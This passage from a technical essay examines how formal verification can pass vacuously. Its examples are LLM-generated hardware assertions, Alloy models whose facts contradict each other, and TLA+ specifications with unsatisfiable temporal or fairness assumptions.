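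Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, did count them. They took two systems that generate assertions with language models, SANGAM and AssertionForge, and ran them on two designs:

| Design | System | Assertions | Vacuous | Formal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i2c | SANGAM | 245 | 72 (29%) | 85.9% |
| i2c | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 (23%) | 73.4% |
| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 (22%) | 73.5% |
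| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 (33%) | 70.3% |

Altogether, 244 of the 905 assertions (27%) were vacuous. IBM's rule of thumb for engineers' formulas in the 1990s was 20%. The comparison is loose because the designs and the ways of counting differ, but language models clearly still produce vacuous passes. The percentages for the generated assertions are shares of all those generated. Only an assertion that passes can pass vacuously, so the share among the passes must be at least as high.

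Mali and Karfa attribute the vacuous assertions to signal names that the language model invents, since an "if" part that depends on a name missing from the RTL may never become true. They also argue that these assertions inflate the coverage figures. This is plausible, but they measured coverage only for the full sets. To show the inflation, they would need to remove the vacuous assertions and measure again.

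*Formal coverage* is JasperGold's combined figure for how much of the design the tool could exercise and how much the assertions check. A low value can still be a useful warning. When Mali and Karfa had a language model write assertions for a small adder from a deliberately vague specification, all 15 assertions passed, but formal coverage was 15.9%. With an even vaguer specification, all eight assertions passed and coverage was 7.5%.

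A formal tool decides whether a pass is vacuous by running further checks on the design. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025), a system that uses GPT-4o to write security properties for chips, instead has a language model decide. Its prompt gives the model nine "vacuity checking rules" and asks it to label each property as non-vacuous or not.

The nine rules are theorems from the literature on vacuity detection, including Kupferman and Vardi's. Some could guide a test, such as the one behind the replacement method, but using it requires running the model checker again. Others, such as the co-NP-completeness result for CTL, only describe how hard vacuity is to detect, so a property cannot satisfy or violate them. The instructions are also confusing because the prompt requires a property to fail at least one condition to count as non-vacuous, whereas the description of the method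 treats a property that violates one of the theorems as vacuous.

One example property in LASA requires that whenever a counter is above 1, it goes down by one at the next moment. Ankireddy and colleagues call this property potentially vacuous, because a counter stuck at 0 or 1 would never be above 1. A formal tool could settle whether the counter is stuck with one reachability check on the circuit. A language model reading the property can recognise a tautology, but otherwise it has to guess what the circuit does.

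Across eight designs, GPT-4o generated 450 properties. Ankireddy and colleagues classed 377 as correct, and 357 of these passed the language model's vacuity check, which rejected the other 20, about 5%. They did not compare its answers with a formal tool's vacuity results, although they were already using JasperGold for the proofs, so it is unknown how many vacuous properties the check missed or how many good ones it wrongly rejected. The 5% is far below the 22% to 33% that Mali and Karfa found. This is a reason to doubt the check, but it does not measure the check's error, because Mali and Karfa studied different systems and mostly different designs.

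LASA's other results are only indirect evidence. Its proof-core coverage was above 80% on all eight designs, but this partly reflects the stopping rule, because the system asks for more properties whenever coverage falls below 80%. Its assertions also found five bugs in a deliberately flawed version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, so some of them are useful. However, the prompts for that exercise included extra material about threats and sensitive data, and the result provides little evidence of how well the model recognises vacuous properties.

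### Sending undetected bugs back to the language model

Inserted bugs can also help to improve a set of assertions. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, built a loop around this idea. GPT 5.4 writes a *harness*, which consists of the assertions, the assumptions about the inputs and any helper code. A program then inserts 20 bugs, one at a time, and runs the harness on each altered design. The *effective kill rate* is

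killed mutants / (all mutants − invalid mutants),

where an invalid mutant is an edit that no longer gives a meaningful circuit. If the rate is below 85%, the language model receives the mutants that survived and strengthens the harness.

A vacuous assertion will seldom kill a mutant, so a harness full of them would score badly and go back for revision. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add that satisfiability checks can find strictly vacuous assertions directly. They do not report how many vacuous assertions the loop rejected.

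Six of the seven designs they tested reached 90% or more. A small processor and a SHA-3 hashing circuit reached 100%, an FFT circuit 93.8%, and two serial-port designs and a display controller 90%. A memory controller stopped at 36.8% after four rounds. The authors attribute this to edits that change internal timing. These edits had no visible effect within the limited number of cycles the checker explores, so the harness may not have been at fault. Other surviving edits changed delays that the checker ignores or code that was switched off.

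These results are weaker evidence for the loop than they seem. Four of the seven designs got their best score in the first round, before any surviving mutant could have helped. Only the display controller and the FFT circuit passed the threshold with a best score from a later round. The order of the steps is also a weakness, because the workflow records the final proof on the original design after it deals with the mutants. A harness containing a false assertion could therefore score well against the mutants, and the error would be found only at the end.

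The language model had different inputs in the two studies, so they don't show that the loop raises detection from 10% to 90%. In AssertLLM2's main test the model is given only the specification, whereas here it was also given the RTL when it wrote the harness. Assertions that describe what the code already does will naturally detect changes to it.

### Full coverage of a wrong design

Every measure so far compares the assertions with a circuit, and the circuit may be wrong. Suppose the specification of the four-state arbiter requires the grant to last for two moments, but the designer misread it as one. The response and no-stray-grant properties still pass and cover 100% of the states. The no-stray-grant property would fail on the correct arbiter, because the request has ended by the second moment of the grant, so an engineer who trusted the coverage figure would conclude that the corrected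 design was the broken one.

Mali and Karfa produced this kind of error with a language model. They put a mistake in the carry logic of a four-bit adder and asked the model to write assertions from the faulty RTL. Each bit position should carry when at least two of its three input bits are 1, but the faulty formula simplifies to A AND B, which ignores the carry from the previous position. Only five of the model's 14 assertions held on the correct adder. An assertion that the carry equals A AND B would pass on the faulty adder and kill any mutant that altered the carry, including one that repaired it.

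In AssertLLM2's second test, the language model gets the specification and RTL containing five bugs. On PRESENT and an FFT circuit, the faulty code helped the model write assertions that exposed the bugs. On two larger designs, the openMSP430 processor and the xgate coprocessor, detection got substantially worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model can follow the faulty code instead of the specification when the bugs are harder to locate.

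Leaving out the RTL avoids this error but makes it harder to get signal names and timing right. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) describe this as a basic trade-off in the field in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*. They conclude that compiling, passing, coverage and bug detection each provide some evidence about an assertion, but none establishes that the assertion states what the specification requires.

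*Design Intent Coverage Revisited* describes how to measure coverage against global properties of the whole system rather than against the circuit. Engineers write these properties first, then more detailed ones for the components. The component properties cover the intent if every behaviour that violates a global property also violates at least one component property. This can reveal a missing component property even when the circuit has the same omission, but it relies on the global properties being correct.

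## Alloy models whose facts contradict each other

Coverage measures compare assertions with a circuit, which has behaviour even without any assertions. An Alloy model consists only of constraints, so two that conflict can remove all of its behaviour. *Overconstraint*, a page of the official Alloy tutorial, calls accidental over-constraint "the bane of declarative modeling".

### A company in which everyone has a boss

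Besides facts, an Alloy author writes predicates and assertions. A *predicate* is a named formula that has no effect until a fact or a command uses it, and an *assertion* is a claim that the author expects to follow from the facts. The author tests assertions with `check` and predicates with `run`, and both commands apply all the facts automatically. This small model of a company shows how they fit together:

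```
sig Employee { boss: set Employee }

fact EveryoneHasABoss { all e: Employee | some e.boss }
fact NoCircles        { no e: Employee | e in e.^boss }

assert OneBoss    { all e: Employee | one e.boss }
assert NotOneBoss { all e: Employee | not one e.boss }
check OneBoss for 5
check NotOneBoss for 5

pred staffed { some Employee }
run staffed for 5
```

Here `e.boss` is the set of e's direct bosses, and `e.^boss` is everyone above e at any distance. The first fact requires every employee to have at least one boss, and the second forbids anyone to be above themselves. Both sound right, but the first makes no exception for the person at the top. Together they require an endless chain of different bosses above every employee, which is impossible in a finite company, so only a company with no employees satisfies both. Raising the scope doesn't help, because Alloy's instances are always finite.

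Both checks pass, although no employee could satisfy both assertions. The command `run staffed` exposes the mistake because it requires an employee and finds no instance.

The less specific command `run {}`, which HASLab describes as the usual first test of a new model, would miss this problem because the company without employees is an instance. For the same reason, an assertion that the company has at least one employee would fail, with the empty company as the counterexample. If the model also declares exactly one founder, with `one sig Founder extends Employee {}`, even the empty company is ruled out, so `run {}` finds no instance and every check passes whatever its assertion is.

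### From a refutation back to the text of the model

To check an assertion, Alloy searches for an instance that satisfies the facts and the assertion's negation. For `OneBoss`, a counterexample is a company that satisfies both facts and has an employee with no boss or more than one. If the facts already rule out every employee, no such company exists, so Alloy finds no counterexample, just as it would if the facts allowed employees and the assertion held.

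Alloy passes the search to a satisfiability solver as a list of *clauses*. Each clause is a list of statements, at least one of which has to be true. Take the command `run staffed for 1`, and let a stand for "Ann is an employee" and b for "Ann is her own boss". The model then comes down to three clauses:

| Source | Clause |
|---|---|
| `staffed` | a |
| `EveryoneHasABoss` | not a, or b |
| `NoCircles` | not a, or not b |

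The solver derives b from the first two clauses and "not b" from the first and third, so no instance exists. Such a derivation is called a *refutation*. The clauses it starts from form an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the constraints that is contradictory by itself. If the model also had facts about salaries and offices, the refutation would not use their clauses.

*Debugging Overconstrained Declarative Models Using Unsatisfiable Cores* (Shlyakhter, Seater and colleagues, 2003) showed how to trace an unsatisfiable core back to the text of the user's model. As Alloy translates the model, it labels each clause with the part of the model that produced it. When the solver returns a core, Alloy marks the parts whose labels appear in it. The other parts are irrelevant to the contradiction. The user can replace them with anything the grammar allows, and the model will still have no instance,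 because every clause of the core remains.

The 2003 cores were correct, but Jackson (2008), in the conference talk *increasing modelling confidence with unsat core*, judged them too big to be useful. A solver stops at the first refutation it finds, which may use unnecessary constraints, and even a small set of clauses can come from a large part of the source text. *Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of Declarative Specifications* (Torlak, Chang and Jackson, 2008) presents an algorithm that guarantees a *minimal* core, one that stops being contradictory if the user removes any single constraint.

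Their algorithm starts from the core that the solver found and removes one constraint. If the remaining constraints still contradict each other, it discards the removed constraint and continues with the smaller core; otherwise, it puts the constraint back. It repeats this until it has tried every constraint. Each trial is a new search, so the algorithm saves time by reusing what the solver already derived from the remaining constraints.

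Torlak and her colleagues tested the method on 21 problems. A hotel model supplied with Alloy had 59 constraints, of which the solver's first core contained 53 and the minimal core 29. The new method took 11 seconds to find the minimal core, and the simplest method, which deletes constraints one by one from the whole model, took 27. A medical problem from a library for testing theorem provers had 41 constraints, of which the first core contained 26 and the minimal core 7. The new method took 85 seconds on this problem, and the simplest had not finished after an hour. The first core contained at least half of the constraints in 20 of the 21 problems, so a user who saw it highlighted would have learned little. The minimal core contained at least half in only seven.

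According to Alloy's guide to unsat cores, the Analyzer produces them only if the user selects a solver that supports them, and only the slowest of the three settings for core size guarantees a minimal core.

### What the core leaves out

In his talk, Jackson explains how to read a core by looking at what is missing from it. If the assertion is missing, the facts conflict by themselves and the model is over-constrained. If all the facts are missing, the assertion is true in every model, so checking it tests nothing. If the core contains the assertion but only a small part of the model, the assertion is probably too weak, because the rest of the model could be wrong without affecting the result.

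Torlak and her co-authors also recognise a scope that is too small by repeating the check at larger scopes and seeing whether the core keeps growing. They modelled refutations in Alloy and asserted that no derivation step ever leads to one of the clauses the refutation started from. At scope 2 the check passed with a small core. The core covered more of the model as the scope grew, and at scope 5 Alloy found a counterexample. For a true assertion, the core stops growing after a while.

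| The core contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Facts but no assertion | The model is over-constrained |
| The assertion but no facts | The assertion is a tautology |
| The assertion and a small part of the model | The assertion is too weak |
| More of the model at each larger scope | The scope is too small |
| The assertion and every definition it concerns | The design satisfies the assertion |

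Jackson points out that running sample scenarios, the usual way to look for over-constraint, does not reveal weak assertions or scopes that are too small. In his example model of a social network, scenarios for joining and for befriending someone both succeeded. The flaw appeared only when two people joined and one then befriended the other, a scenario that did not fit within the scope.

The company with a founder shows that these patterns are less clear-cut in practice. The founder's declaration and the two facts contradict each other and form a minimal core. The two facts and the negated `OneBoss` also form a minimal core, because the negated assertion requires an employee just as the founder's declaration does. If Alloy returns the second core, it highlights the assertion and both facts, which looks like a healthy pass. Shlyakhter et al. note that when a model has no instances, some core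 omits the assertion, but the solver may return a different one. An author who suspects over-constraint should therefore ask for the core of a `run` command, which contains no assertion that could replace the founder's declaration.

Torlak and her co-authors had the same problem in the first version of their model of refutations. They asserted that a set of clauses cannot have both a satisfying instance and a refutation, and Alloy found no counterexample. The unsatisfiable core included the assertion but left out the whole definition of an instance, and it stayed the same at scopes 4, 5 and 6. The assertion should have depended on that definition. The definition of a derivation step mistakenly required any clause used in a step to be combinable with itself. Only a clause that contains both a statement and its negation meets that requirement, and another fact ruled such clauses out, so no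 step was possible. Since every refutation needed at least one step, the model contained no refutations.

### Over-constraint that leaves some instances

A total contradiction is the easier case. Shlyakhter and his co-authors ran their tool on a model they believed was sound, of a protocol that devices on a Firewire cable use to elect a leader. The model declared seven types of operation, but the command that checked for a single leader used a scope of six, so no instance could exist. The modellers had added the seventh type at the last minute and forgotten to change the scope. The unsatisfiable core pinpointed the declaration immediately.

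If the facts still allow some instances, `run` finds them, and the author has no reason to suspect a problem. Core extraction can still help, as it did with a model of a web cache that was supposed to never give a user an expired page. One fact required every server to hold only fresh pages, on the assumption that the original source of a page is reliable. But the model also counted the cache as a server, so the fact guaranteed the property that the cache had to achieve. The check passed, and the core left out the line describing how the cache updates its contents. One of the paper's authors had made this mistake unwittingly while simplifying a larger model. After the correction, the core included almost the whole model.

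Iolus, a scheme for sending encrypted messages to a group, splits the group into subgroups, each with its own key. One model of it wrongly shared each subgroup's key with everyone in the subgroups below, which ruled out many legitimate runs. The modellers checked that nobody outside the group could read its messages. The check passed, and its core misleadingly contained most of the model, because the remaining runs were varied enough for most of the constraints to matter. The modellers then repeated the check on runs with at least three key servers. The new core left out both the rules for the system's steps and the property itself, so the facts alone excluded every such run. This method can reveal such errors, but the user has to guess which kind of run is missing.

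The tool did not locate an earlier mistake in the Firewire model. The modeller had declared each type of operation with the keyword `static`, which limited it to a single object. That object was tied to one node or one link, so each operation could happen in only one place throughout a run. With six nodes, Alloy found no run longer than four states without a repeated state, yet the assertion that some node wins within that bound failed. The modellers found the mistake by cutting the model down piece by piece, using cores to help decide what to cut.

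Alloy's tutorial says of such partial cases that most modellers find them the main cost in time when debugging a model.

### Runs that get stuck

A model that describes behaviour over time can have no instances even though no two of its facts look contradictory. Before version 6, Alloy users represented time by putting states in order and writing a fact that some operation leads from each state to the next. The Alloy tutorial's version of this fact exempts the last state, which has no successor. Shlyakhter and his co-authors list forgetting this exemption as a common mistake. Without it, the model has no instances, because no operation can lead from the last state to a state that doesn't exist.

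The exemption does not solve the whole problem, because the ordering has a fixed length. With ten states in order, every run must take exactly nine steps, so a run that gets stuck after five is not an instance. CSCI 1710's *Finite Traces* (2023) handles this in a noughts-and-crosses model by adding a do-nothing step that repeats the board once the game is over. If the model lacked this step and also forbade moves after a win, every instance with ten boards would be a game that filled all nine squares. Alloy would then pass the false assertion that nobody ever wins in five moves. With eleven boards the model would have no instances, so every assertion would pass.

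Alloy's description of version 6 defines an instance as an infinite sequence of states, which the Analyzer represents as a finite sequence with a loop from the last state back to itself or an earlier one. Practical Alloy's *A temporal logic primer* explains that runs have to be infinite because, in the last state of a finite run, it is unclear whether "P holds in the next state" should count as true or false, and either choice has odd consequences.

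The no-entry lock design always gets stuck in WW, so it has no infinite run, and a direct translation into Alloy 6 has no instances. Mutual exclusion therefore passes, as does the claim that both processes are always critical. TLC would report a deadlock here by default, but a TLA+ specification can end up with no behaviours for another reason.

Practical Alloy's *Behavioral modeling* confirms that Alloy drops runs that cannot continue. Its example is a file-sharing web application in which users upload files, share them through single-use tokens, move them to a trash bin, restore them and empty the bin. Without a *stuttering* step, in which nothing changes, the only valid runs are those in which someone restores a file or empties the bin. In all other runs, the tokens are eventually used up, every file is in the bin and no further step is possible. The book recommends adding a stuttering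 step so that a stuck run can continue forever by repeating its last state.

Dead ends can also hide the bug the author is looking for. If `Leave` in the unlocked design is changed so that a process may leave only while the other is not critical, two processes that are both critical can never move again. The run that reaches CC cannot continue, so Alloy doesn't count it as an instance, and mutual exclusion passes for a design without a lock. Many other runs remain in which both processes write, so `run` commands give no warning. TLC would find the collision because it tests an invariant in each state it reaches, whether or not the run can continue. With a stuttering step, Alloy also finds it, as the run II, WI, WW, CW, CC that then stays at CC.

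Liveness properties need fairness assumptions when a model includes a stuttering step. An author may be tempted to delete the step instead, but doing so also removes every run that ends in a dead end.

The bound on the number of steps can have the same effect as a dead end. If the user sets no bound, Alloy 6 considers only runs that loop back within ten steps. A design that counts to twenty before starting again, and has no stuttering step, has no such run, so every check on it passes. The manual for Forge, the Alloy-like teaching tool used in the Brown course, warns about systems that need more steps to loop back than the limit allows. Alloy 6 can search without this bound if the user writes `for 1.. steps` and has installed a suitable model checker, although the search may run out of time or memory.

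### Predicates instead of facts

Hillel Wayne, in *Don't let Alloy facts make your specs a fiction*, argues that people writing Alloy specifications use facts too readily. His example is a package manager, which installs software along with the packages it depends on. Alloy's first instances include a package that depends on itself, and a beginner would rule this out with a fact. However, the dependencies come from a text file, and someone could list a package as its own dependency by mistake. The package manager should reject such a file, but Alloy can't check that it does, because the fact prevents the Analyzer from ever producing one. Wayne points out that programmers are right to make illegal states impossible in their code, but a specification also covers the world around the code, where illegal states can occur.

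He recommends turning the constraint into a predicate and naming it in each command that relies on it, as in `check {no_cycles implies some_property}`. He still uses facts for purposes such as leaving out cases that another program handles, excluding uninteresting instances and speeding up a slow model.

Turning facts into predicates does not by itself prevent vacuous passes. If the company's two facts become predicates, the claim that they together imply `OneBoss` still passes, now through antecedent failure. But the author can then test the assumptions separately. A company with employees can satisfy either predicate alone but not both, so three `run` commands, one for each predicate and one for both, locate the conflict without an unsat core. With facts, she would have to comment out each in turn.

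Declarations can also constrain a model, and an author following Wayne's advice might not look there. Shlyakhter and his co-authors describe beginners who model leader election and declare the leader in each state with the old keyword `option`, which allows at most one. The assertion that there is never more than one leader then passes whatever the election algorithm does. The core makes the mistake clear because it contains only the constraint from that declaration.

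### Instances that the model must allow

An author can also test a model against concrete examples. A *positive test* describes one complete instance that the model should allow, and a *negative test* describes one that it should exclude. For the company, a positive test might consist of two people, one of whom reports to the other:

```
run TwoPeople {
  some disj ann, bea: Employee {
    Employee = ann + bea
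    boss = ann -> bea
  }
} for 2 expect 1
```

The last two words, `expect 1`, mean that the author expects an instance. Alloy finds none because Bea has no boss, and this mismatch exposes the faulty fact. Negative tests, which end in `expect 0`, cannot reveal over-constraint because a model with no instances passes all of them.

Writing such tests by hand takes a lot of work. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, had language models write them from requirements in plain English. They used 43 requirements from four small teaching examples and asked for three positive and three negative tests for each, 258 in all. A test counted as valid if Alloy could run it and its result agreed with a correct formula that the models never saw. With the full prompt, which included several examples, 96% of GPT-5's tests were valid, compared with 81%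 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67% for the smaller GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5's share fell to 79% with one example. With none it was 46%, mostly because of syntax errors.

They then ran the tests on thousands of wrong formulas that students had written for the same requirements. One positive and one negative test per requirement missed an average of 38% of the wrong formulas. Three of each missed 9.9%, and five of each missed 6.4%. These averages cover only requirements for which every test was valid (35 of the 43 in the largest suites), so they leave out some of the harder ones. They also combine formulas that allow too much with formulas that allow too little, so it is unclear how well the tests detect over-constraint.

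One requirement in the set was that only students can be enrolled in courses. The students' most common mistake was to write that no professor is enrolled. This formula passed the two tests that Cunha and Macedo show, one with an enrolled student and one with an enrolled professor who is not a student. It is over-constrained because a person in this model can be both a professor and a student. Only a positive test with such a person would reveal the error, and someone who assumed that professors are never students would not think to write one.

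GPT-5 made a comparable mistake with the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". It took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, when the intended meaning was professors who teach a course together. Many students had made the same mistake. All three of GPT-5's negative tests were invalid in each of its three runs. If the same model had also written the formula, the formula and the tests could have agreed on the wrong reading. The study does not cover behaviour over time either, so it provides no evidence about tests for models that get stuck.

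A weaker test, which needs no examples, is to check whether the formula has any instance. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas* that a generated formula with no instance is most likely wrong. This test would catch the company with a founder but not the original version, which has the empty company as an instance.

### When a language model chooses between fact and predicate

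Rashid and Malik (2026), in *LLM2Alloy*, show how a language model can turn a requirement into an assumption. They studied Flipper, a Python library that lets developers switch software features on and off by name. Its documentation states that every switch has a unique name. They gave GPT-4o the documentation and the source code in separate sessions and asked for an Alloy model each time. GPT-4o wrote uniqueness as a predicate when working from the documentation and as a fact when working from the code.

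Rashid and Malik then had GPT-4o write Python tests from each model and ran them on the real library. In all three repetitions, the tests from the documentation-based model included one that created the same name twice and checked for an error, but the library accepted the duplicate, contrary to its documentation. None of the tests from the code-based model revealed this. GPT-4o also wrote tests directly from the documentation, without any Alloy model. Each of three runs produced 37 tests that all passed and covered 68% of the library's branches, but none tried a duplicate name.

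Rashid and Malik attribute the difference to the choice between fact and predicate. This is plausible, since prompting for tests of a model's constraints may well produce tests of its predicates and not of its background assumptions. But the two models also differed in other ways. For example, the documentation-based model included a step for creating a switch whose guard required that the name did not yet exist, which could have led to the test by itself. For a second library, Cerberus, the code-based model led to two tests that the documentation-based model had missed. The evidence comes from one bug in one library, Flipper, and Rashid and Malik had not yet submitted the bug to its maintainers.

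They also left running the Alloy Analyzer for future work, so GPT-4o wrote the tests from the text of the models alone. In the Analyzer, the fact would have made any check that names are unique pass vacuously, even if the model's creation step, like Flipper's own code, never looked for an existing name.

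## A TLA+ specification that satisfies every temporal property

Just as contradictory facts can leave an Alloy model without instances, an assumption about the future that no run can meet leaves a TLA+ specification without behaviours. Wright (2021), in *Trouble Verifying Sorting Property on A Simple Spec*, posted such a case to the TLA+ mailing list. His specification described sorting abstractly, as a single step that puts a list in order. It assumed both that the list ends up in ascending order and that it ends up in descending order, and TLC reported that both happen. Hillel Wayne replied that no behaviour meets both assumptions, which makes the specification equivalent to *false*.

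Wright was worried that he could make the same mistake in a more complex system and never notice. He answered with a smaller module, whose main lines are these:

```
Init == A = 1
Next == A' = 1
EventuallyRubbish == <>(A = 999)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars /\ <>[](A = 0)
```

Under `Spec`, the variable A starts at 1, every step sets it to 1 or leaves it unchanged, and from some moment on it stays at 0. The last requirement contradicts the others, so no behavior satisfies `Spec`. TLC therefore accepts `EventuallyRubbish`, the claim that A eventually reaches 999.

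### What TLC does with the contradiction

TLC uses `Init` and `Next` to build the *state graph*, which consists of the reachable states and the steps between them. It treats the rest of the specification as a temporal assumption. The graph for Wright's specification has one state, A = 1, and one step, from that state to itself.

To check a temporal property, TLC searches the graph for an infinite path that satisfies the assumption and violates the property. If the graph is finite, such a path must eventually go round in cycles, so TLC looks for suitable cycles. TLA+'s *Liveness Checking Algorithm in TLC*, a page with text generated by DeepWiki, outlines this method. A counterexample to `EventuallyRubbish` would be a path on which A settles at 0 without ever having been 999. The only path is 1, 1, 1, ..., which never settles at 0, so TLC finds no counterexample. The same happens with any other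 property checked this way.

Wright concluded that TLC would approve any property at all, but that isn't quite right. TLC tests invariants in each state as it builds the graph, and the temporal assumption plays no part in this. Merz (2021), in *About machine-closed Fairness Property*, confirmed that TLC ignores fairness assumptions when it checks invariants. Stephan Merz, a computer scientist who answers many questions on the list, added that TLC recognises an invariant even if the user enters it as a temporal property with `[]` in front. For Wright's module, these rules give the following results:

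| Property | Where TLC tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `<>(A = 999)` | Infinite paths that meet the assumption | Passes |
| `<>[](A = 999)` | Infinite paths that meet the assumption | Passes |
| `<>FALSE` | Infinite paths that meet the assumption | Passes |
| `A = 999`, as an invariant | Every state in the graph | Fails |
| `[](A = 999)` | Every state in the graph | Fails |

A false invariant is therefore still caught if it fails somewhere in the state graph. Lamport (2019), in *Proving false with fairness*, pointed out that these failures are, strictly speaking, the wrong answers. A contradictory specification implies every formula, including *false*, so the invariants should pass too. This inconsistency happens to help people who are looking for bugs.

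### Machine closure

Most TLA+ specifications avoid this problem because the only temporal assumptions they include are fairness assumptions. *Weak fairness*, written `WF`, assumes that a step is eventually taken if it stays possible. *Strong fairness*, written `SF`, makes the stronger assumption that a step is eventually taken if it becomes possible again and again.

In *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, Lamport (2019) proves that neither weak nor strong fairness can rule out every behavior of a specification if `Next` allows the fair step. Any finite run that obeys `Init` and `Next` can be extended one state at a time, by taking the fair step whenever it is possible and any other step that `Next` allows when it isn't. If no step is possible, the run repeats its last state forever. The extended run still obeys `Next` because the fair step does, and it satisfies the fairness assumption because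 it takes the fair step whenever it can. The result also holds for several fair steps.

The proof shows that the specification is *machine closed*, a term for which Lamport cites his 1991 paper with Martín Abadi. A specification is machine closed if every finite run that `Init` and `Next` allow can continue into an infinite run that also meets the temporal assumption. Wright's module is not machine closed, because the run consisting of the single state A = 1 has no such continuation.

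Fairness can also break machine closure if it applies to a step outside `Next`. In Lamport's example, a counter goes up by one at each step, and the specification assumes weak fairness on going up by two. In TLA+, whether a step is possible depends only on the step's own formula, so going up by two always counts as possible and fairness requires it. `Next` never permits it, so no behaviour satisfies the specification.

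An assumption can also rule out only some behaviours. In another of Lamport's examples, a number starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The temporal assumption is that the number is odd infinitely often. Once multiplied by an even number, it stays even, so the assumption forbids multiplying by 2, 4 or 6, although `Next` includes all three. Lamport objects that a reader can't tell from `Next` which steps such a specification allows.

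Authors have understandable reasons to write assumptions like this. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) describes an elevator model in which the elevator can stay between floors forever. The most direct fix is to add a temporal formula that rules this out, but the post warns that an arbitrary temporal formula may also accidentally restrict which steps the model allows.

An engineer might see little sign of this problem in the no-entry lock. Suppose the version in which a waiting process can give up after a timeout also assumes that every waiting process eventually becomes critical. Because no process can enter the critical section, the only run that meets this assumption is the one in which both processes stay idle forever. TLC would build the same graph as before and again find no deadlock. A reachability check would also succeed, because TLC tests invariants on the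 graph without applying the assumption, and so refutes the invariant that the first process never waits. The temporal check, however, covers only the idle run.

The way to expose this is to state the same claim in a form that TLC checks along paths:

```
(st[1] = "waiting") ~> FALSE
```

`P ~> Q` ("P leads to Q") requires that whenever P holds, Q holds then or later. With *false* in place of Q, as in IBM's replacement test, the formula means that the first process never waits. TLC should refute this for any sound lock. With this specification the formula would pass, although TLC refutes the equivalent invariant.

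No real process could behave as this specification requires, because it would have to know in advance that it would never get access to the file and therefore not ask for it. The blog post *Machine Closure* (2020) illustrates this with an agent that can see only its next move. Without a map of the whole layout, the agent can't know that it is heading for a dead end.

In Wright's thread, Lamport (2021) called Wright's assumption "an egregious form of non-fairness" and recommended writing the liveness part only as weak and strong fairness on steps that belong to `Next`. He had departed from this rule once in his career, for a database condition called serializability, and knew of no way to tell whether an arbitrary liveness formula is safe to add.

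### Breaking the rule by accident

Wright wrote his module to make a point, but other users have written empty specifications unintentionally. Helwer (2018), in *TLC fails to invalidate temporal invariant*, modelled users who gain and lose access to devices through two steps, `Authorize` and `Revoke`. In `Next` he had joined the steps with "and" instead of "or", a mistake he said he had made several times. A single step then had to add and remove the same permission, so no step was possible. He had also assumed weak fairness on each step separately. `Authorize` is possible by itself, so fairness required it while `Next` forbade it. No behaviour could satisfy both, so TLC accepted the claim that some user eventually gains access to some device.

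Helwer found the mistake through action coverage, which showed that TLC had taken neither step. TLC's deadlock check should also have found it, since the initial state has no successor, so he had presumably switched that check off. Merz suggested also checking the invariant that nobody ever has any permission. The specification's author would expect this check to fail, but it passes.

In 2019 Philippe Queinnec told the list that he had lost a lot of time to a typing mistake of this kind in a specification of about 500 lines. He reduced it to a module in which x starts at 0, the only step sets x to 1, and weak fairness applies to setting x to 3. He demonstrated the problem with the property `<>FALSE`. No behaviour can satisfy this formula, so TLC can accept it only if there are no behaviours left to check. The formula is therefore a convenient one-line test for an empty specification, and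 using it requires no knowledge of the design. It would not expose the lock above, because one idle run remains and violates the formula.

Wayne (2023), in *Guarantee machine closure with this one weird trick*, describes fairness on a step outside `Next` as a hidden constraint on the whole specification that filters out behaviours in which the step is possible. That description is slightly too broad for weak fairness, which excludes a behaviour only if the step stays possible and never happens. Wayne thinks adding such fairness by mistake is mostly avoidable in a single file, but not when combining modules that share variables.

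An author who isn't sure whether a step belongs to `Next` can use TLC to check. Lamport's first suggestion for doing this was wrong, as he noted in a correction. A better version lets the model take only the doubtful step and checks that each such step is also a `Next` step. But if the step isn't possible in any initial state, TLC never takes it, and the check passes vacuously. Lamport therefore recommends starting from every state that satisfies a suitable invariant, not only from the initial states.

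### Fairness that the real system does not provide

A specification can be machine closed and still assume too much. The locked design of the two-process example satisfies "every waiting process eventually enters" only under strong fairness on `Enter`. If the real lock has no queue and lets whichever process gets there first take the file, nothing guarantees that fairness.

钱 (2022), in *Question about "Temporal formula is a tautology" in fairness*, shows how trying to get a specification to pass can lead an author to such an assumption. The specification described two-phase commit, a protocol in which a transaction manager makes several participants either all commit a change or all abort it. To pass the liveness check, 钱 had assumed strong fairness on nearly every step that handles a message. Merz rewrote the assumptions, leaving out the manager's reboots, and found that weak fairness on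 a few groups of steps was enough.

A further check produced a counterexample in which the manager has decided to abort and is collecting confirmations from the participants. It records one, reboots, loses the record and starts again, forever. 钱 removed the counterexample by inventing a step that records all the confirmations at once and assuming strong fairness on it. TLC then passed the specification.

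Merz suggested instead applying fairness to the existing step only when it records the last missing confirmation. When 钱 tried this, TLC found the endless loop again. The manager never gets down to one missing confirmation in the loop, so the restricted step is never possible and the fairness condition has no effect. The invented step is possible however many confirmations are missing, so fairness on it excludes the loop, but this in effect assumes that the manager stays up long enough to collect them all.

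It may be reasonable to assume that the coordinator eventually stops rebooting, since few protocols can finish otherwise. But the added formula never mentions reboots, so a reader would probably take it for a rule about handling messages. An author can find assumptions like this by removing the added formulas one at a time and reading any counterexample that appears. If the real system could behave that way, the pass depended on a guarantee that nobody has given.

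### State constraints

Specification writers often keep the state graph finite with a *state constraint*. The cap on the counter in the first section was one, and it left no fair behaviour to check. Queinnec had the same problem in the specification that contained his typing mistake.

*State-constraints and liveness* (Newcombe, 2012) describes a state constraint that cut runs short, which made TLC falsely report that some operations never finished. On Merz's advice, Chris Newcombe added the assumption that the variables keep changing forever. TLC then reported no errors, even for several "leads to" properties that he knew were false and had included on purpose at Lamport's suggestion. Merz explained that if a counter can only go up and the constraint caps it, every run must eventually stop changing, so no run meets the added assumption.

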